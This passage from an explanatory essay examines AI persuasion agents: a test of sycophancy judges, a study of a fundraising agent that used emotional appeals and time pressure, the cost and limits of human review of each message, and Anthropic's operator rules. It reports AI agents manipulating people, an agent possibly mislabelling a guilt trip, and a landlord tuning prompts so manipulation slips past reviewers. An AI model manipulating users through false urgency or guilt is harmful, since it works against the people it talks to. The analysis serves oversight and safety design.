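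A developer who wants to encourage such replies needs a judge that can tell kindness from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) includes a test for this. A language model wrote two replies to each of 50 requests for advice or support, including 20 from people an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Both replies began with the same sympathetic sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other endorsed the user's view. Since the replies were equally warm, a good judge should flag only the second.

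The scorer from ELEPHANT, an existing sycophancy test, flagged some warm replies that plainly disagreed with the user. One of these replies told a user that promising someone a job without a written offer had "created real harm". The judge developed for *FIGS* did not flag it. A developer who used the ELEPHANT scorer as a penalty could make an agent colder without making it more honest.

The method would need a small change for the tenant, because a persuasive agent doesn't always agree with the person it is talking to. Both messages could begin, "I can hear how worried you are. The plan costs $200 a month, and you have $150 left." One would end, "Signing tonight would put your mind at rest." The other would end, "Over 18 months it would be about $133 a month, so let's ask for that." To be useful here, a judge would have to score the two messages differently.

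### Having a person approve each message

An operator can also put a person between the agent and the recipient. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for any real use of its fundraising agent, especially in sensitive settings. The agent, built on GPT-4o, picks from 31 strategies before it writes each message. It won donations in 83% of simulated conversations, compared with 55% for an agent without a list of strategies. Among simulated people who began by firmly refusing to donate, the rates were 50% and 8%.

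The researchers are concerned by that last result. About a quarter of the agent's messages used an emotional appeal, and a few used time pressure. The researchers acknowledge that both can cause anxiety, but they didn't measure how the recipients felt, and GPT-4o played both the recipients and the fundraiser.

They propose three layers of protection. The agent would run on a model with extensive safety training. A separate detector would block emotional appeals or time pressure that seemed too stressful or that targeted vulnerable people. A human operator would approve each message before it was sent. The detector and the approval step are plans for future deployment, so the study provides no evidence of how well they work. The safety training looks like weak protection, since the researchers themselves cite PersuSafety's finding that most models use manipulative tactics.

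The agent names its strategy before writing, so an operator can remove "time pressure" from the list of strategies or send every emotional appeal for review. But the agent chooses the label, and it could unintentionally mislabel a guilt trip as "personalisation".

Reviewing every message also takes a lot of time. If a letting agency's AI agent writes 2,000 messages a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes almost 17 hours. Suppose 2% of the messages apply unfair pressure, and a judge model catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 130 messages, which a person could check in just over an hour, but eight bad messages would go out unreviewed. Thirty seconds is also very little time to notice that the agent held a message back until the tenant was panicking. The reviewer would need to see the earlier conversation and the time of sending,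 and would have to be free to reject a message that was likely to get a signature, so someone paid by the signature would be a poor choice.

### What an operator may ask for

Under Anthropic's rules, a business can restrict what Claude discusses and give it a different name and personality, but it can't make Claude work against its users. Even if the business asks it to, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting their emotions. The landlord may therefore ask the agent to seek a signature by 30 June, but not to say that the deadline is tonight or that a good mother would sign.

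This protection applies most clearly when the tenant is using the landlord's chat service. If the agent emails her on the landlord's behalf, she may count as the other party in a negotiation. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards her, but it doesn't have to represent her interests, so it might not volunteer that the landlord would accept a longer plan.

A landlord can also evade the rule without asking for anything improper. The agency might write 20 sets of polite instructions, try each on 500 tenants, and keep the set that gets the most signatures. That set might describe the agent as "a caring parent who understands what families go through". Nobody has told the agent to use guilt, and a reviewer at Anthropic would find nothing objectionable in the instructions. But the agency has chosen them for their results, just as training with an outcome reward favors whatever behavior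 gets results, and it may never find out why they worked.
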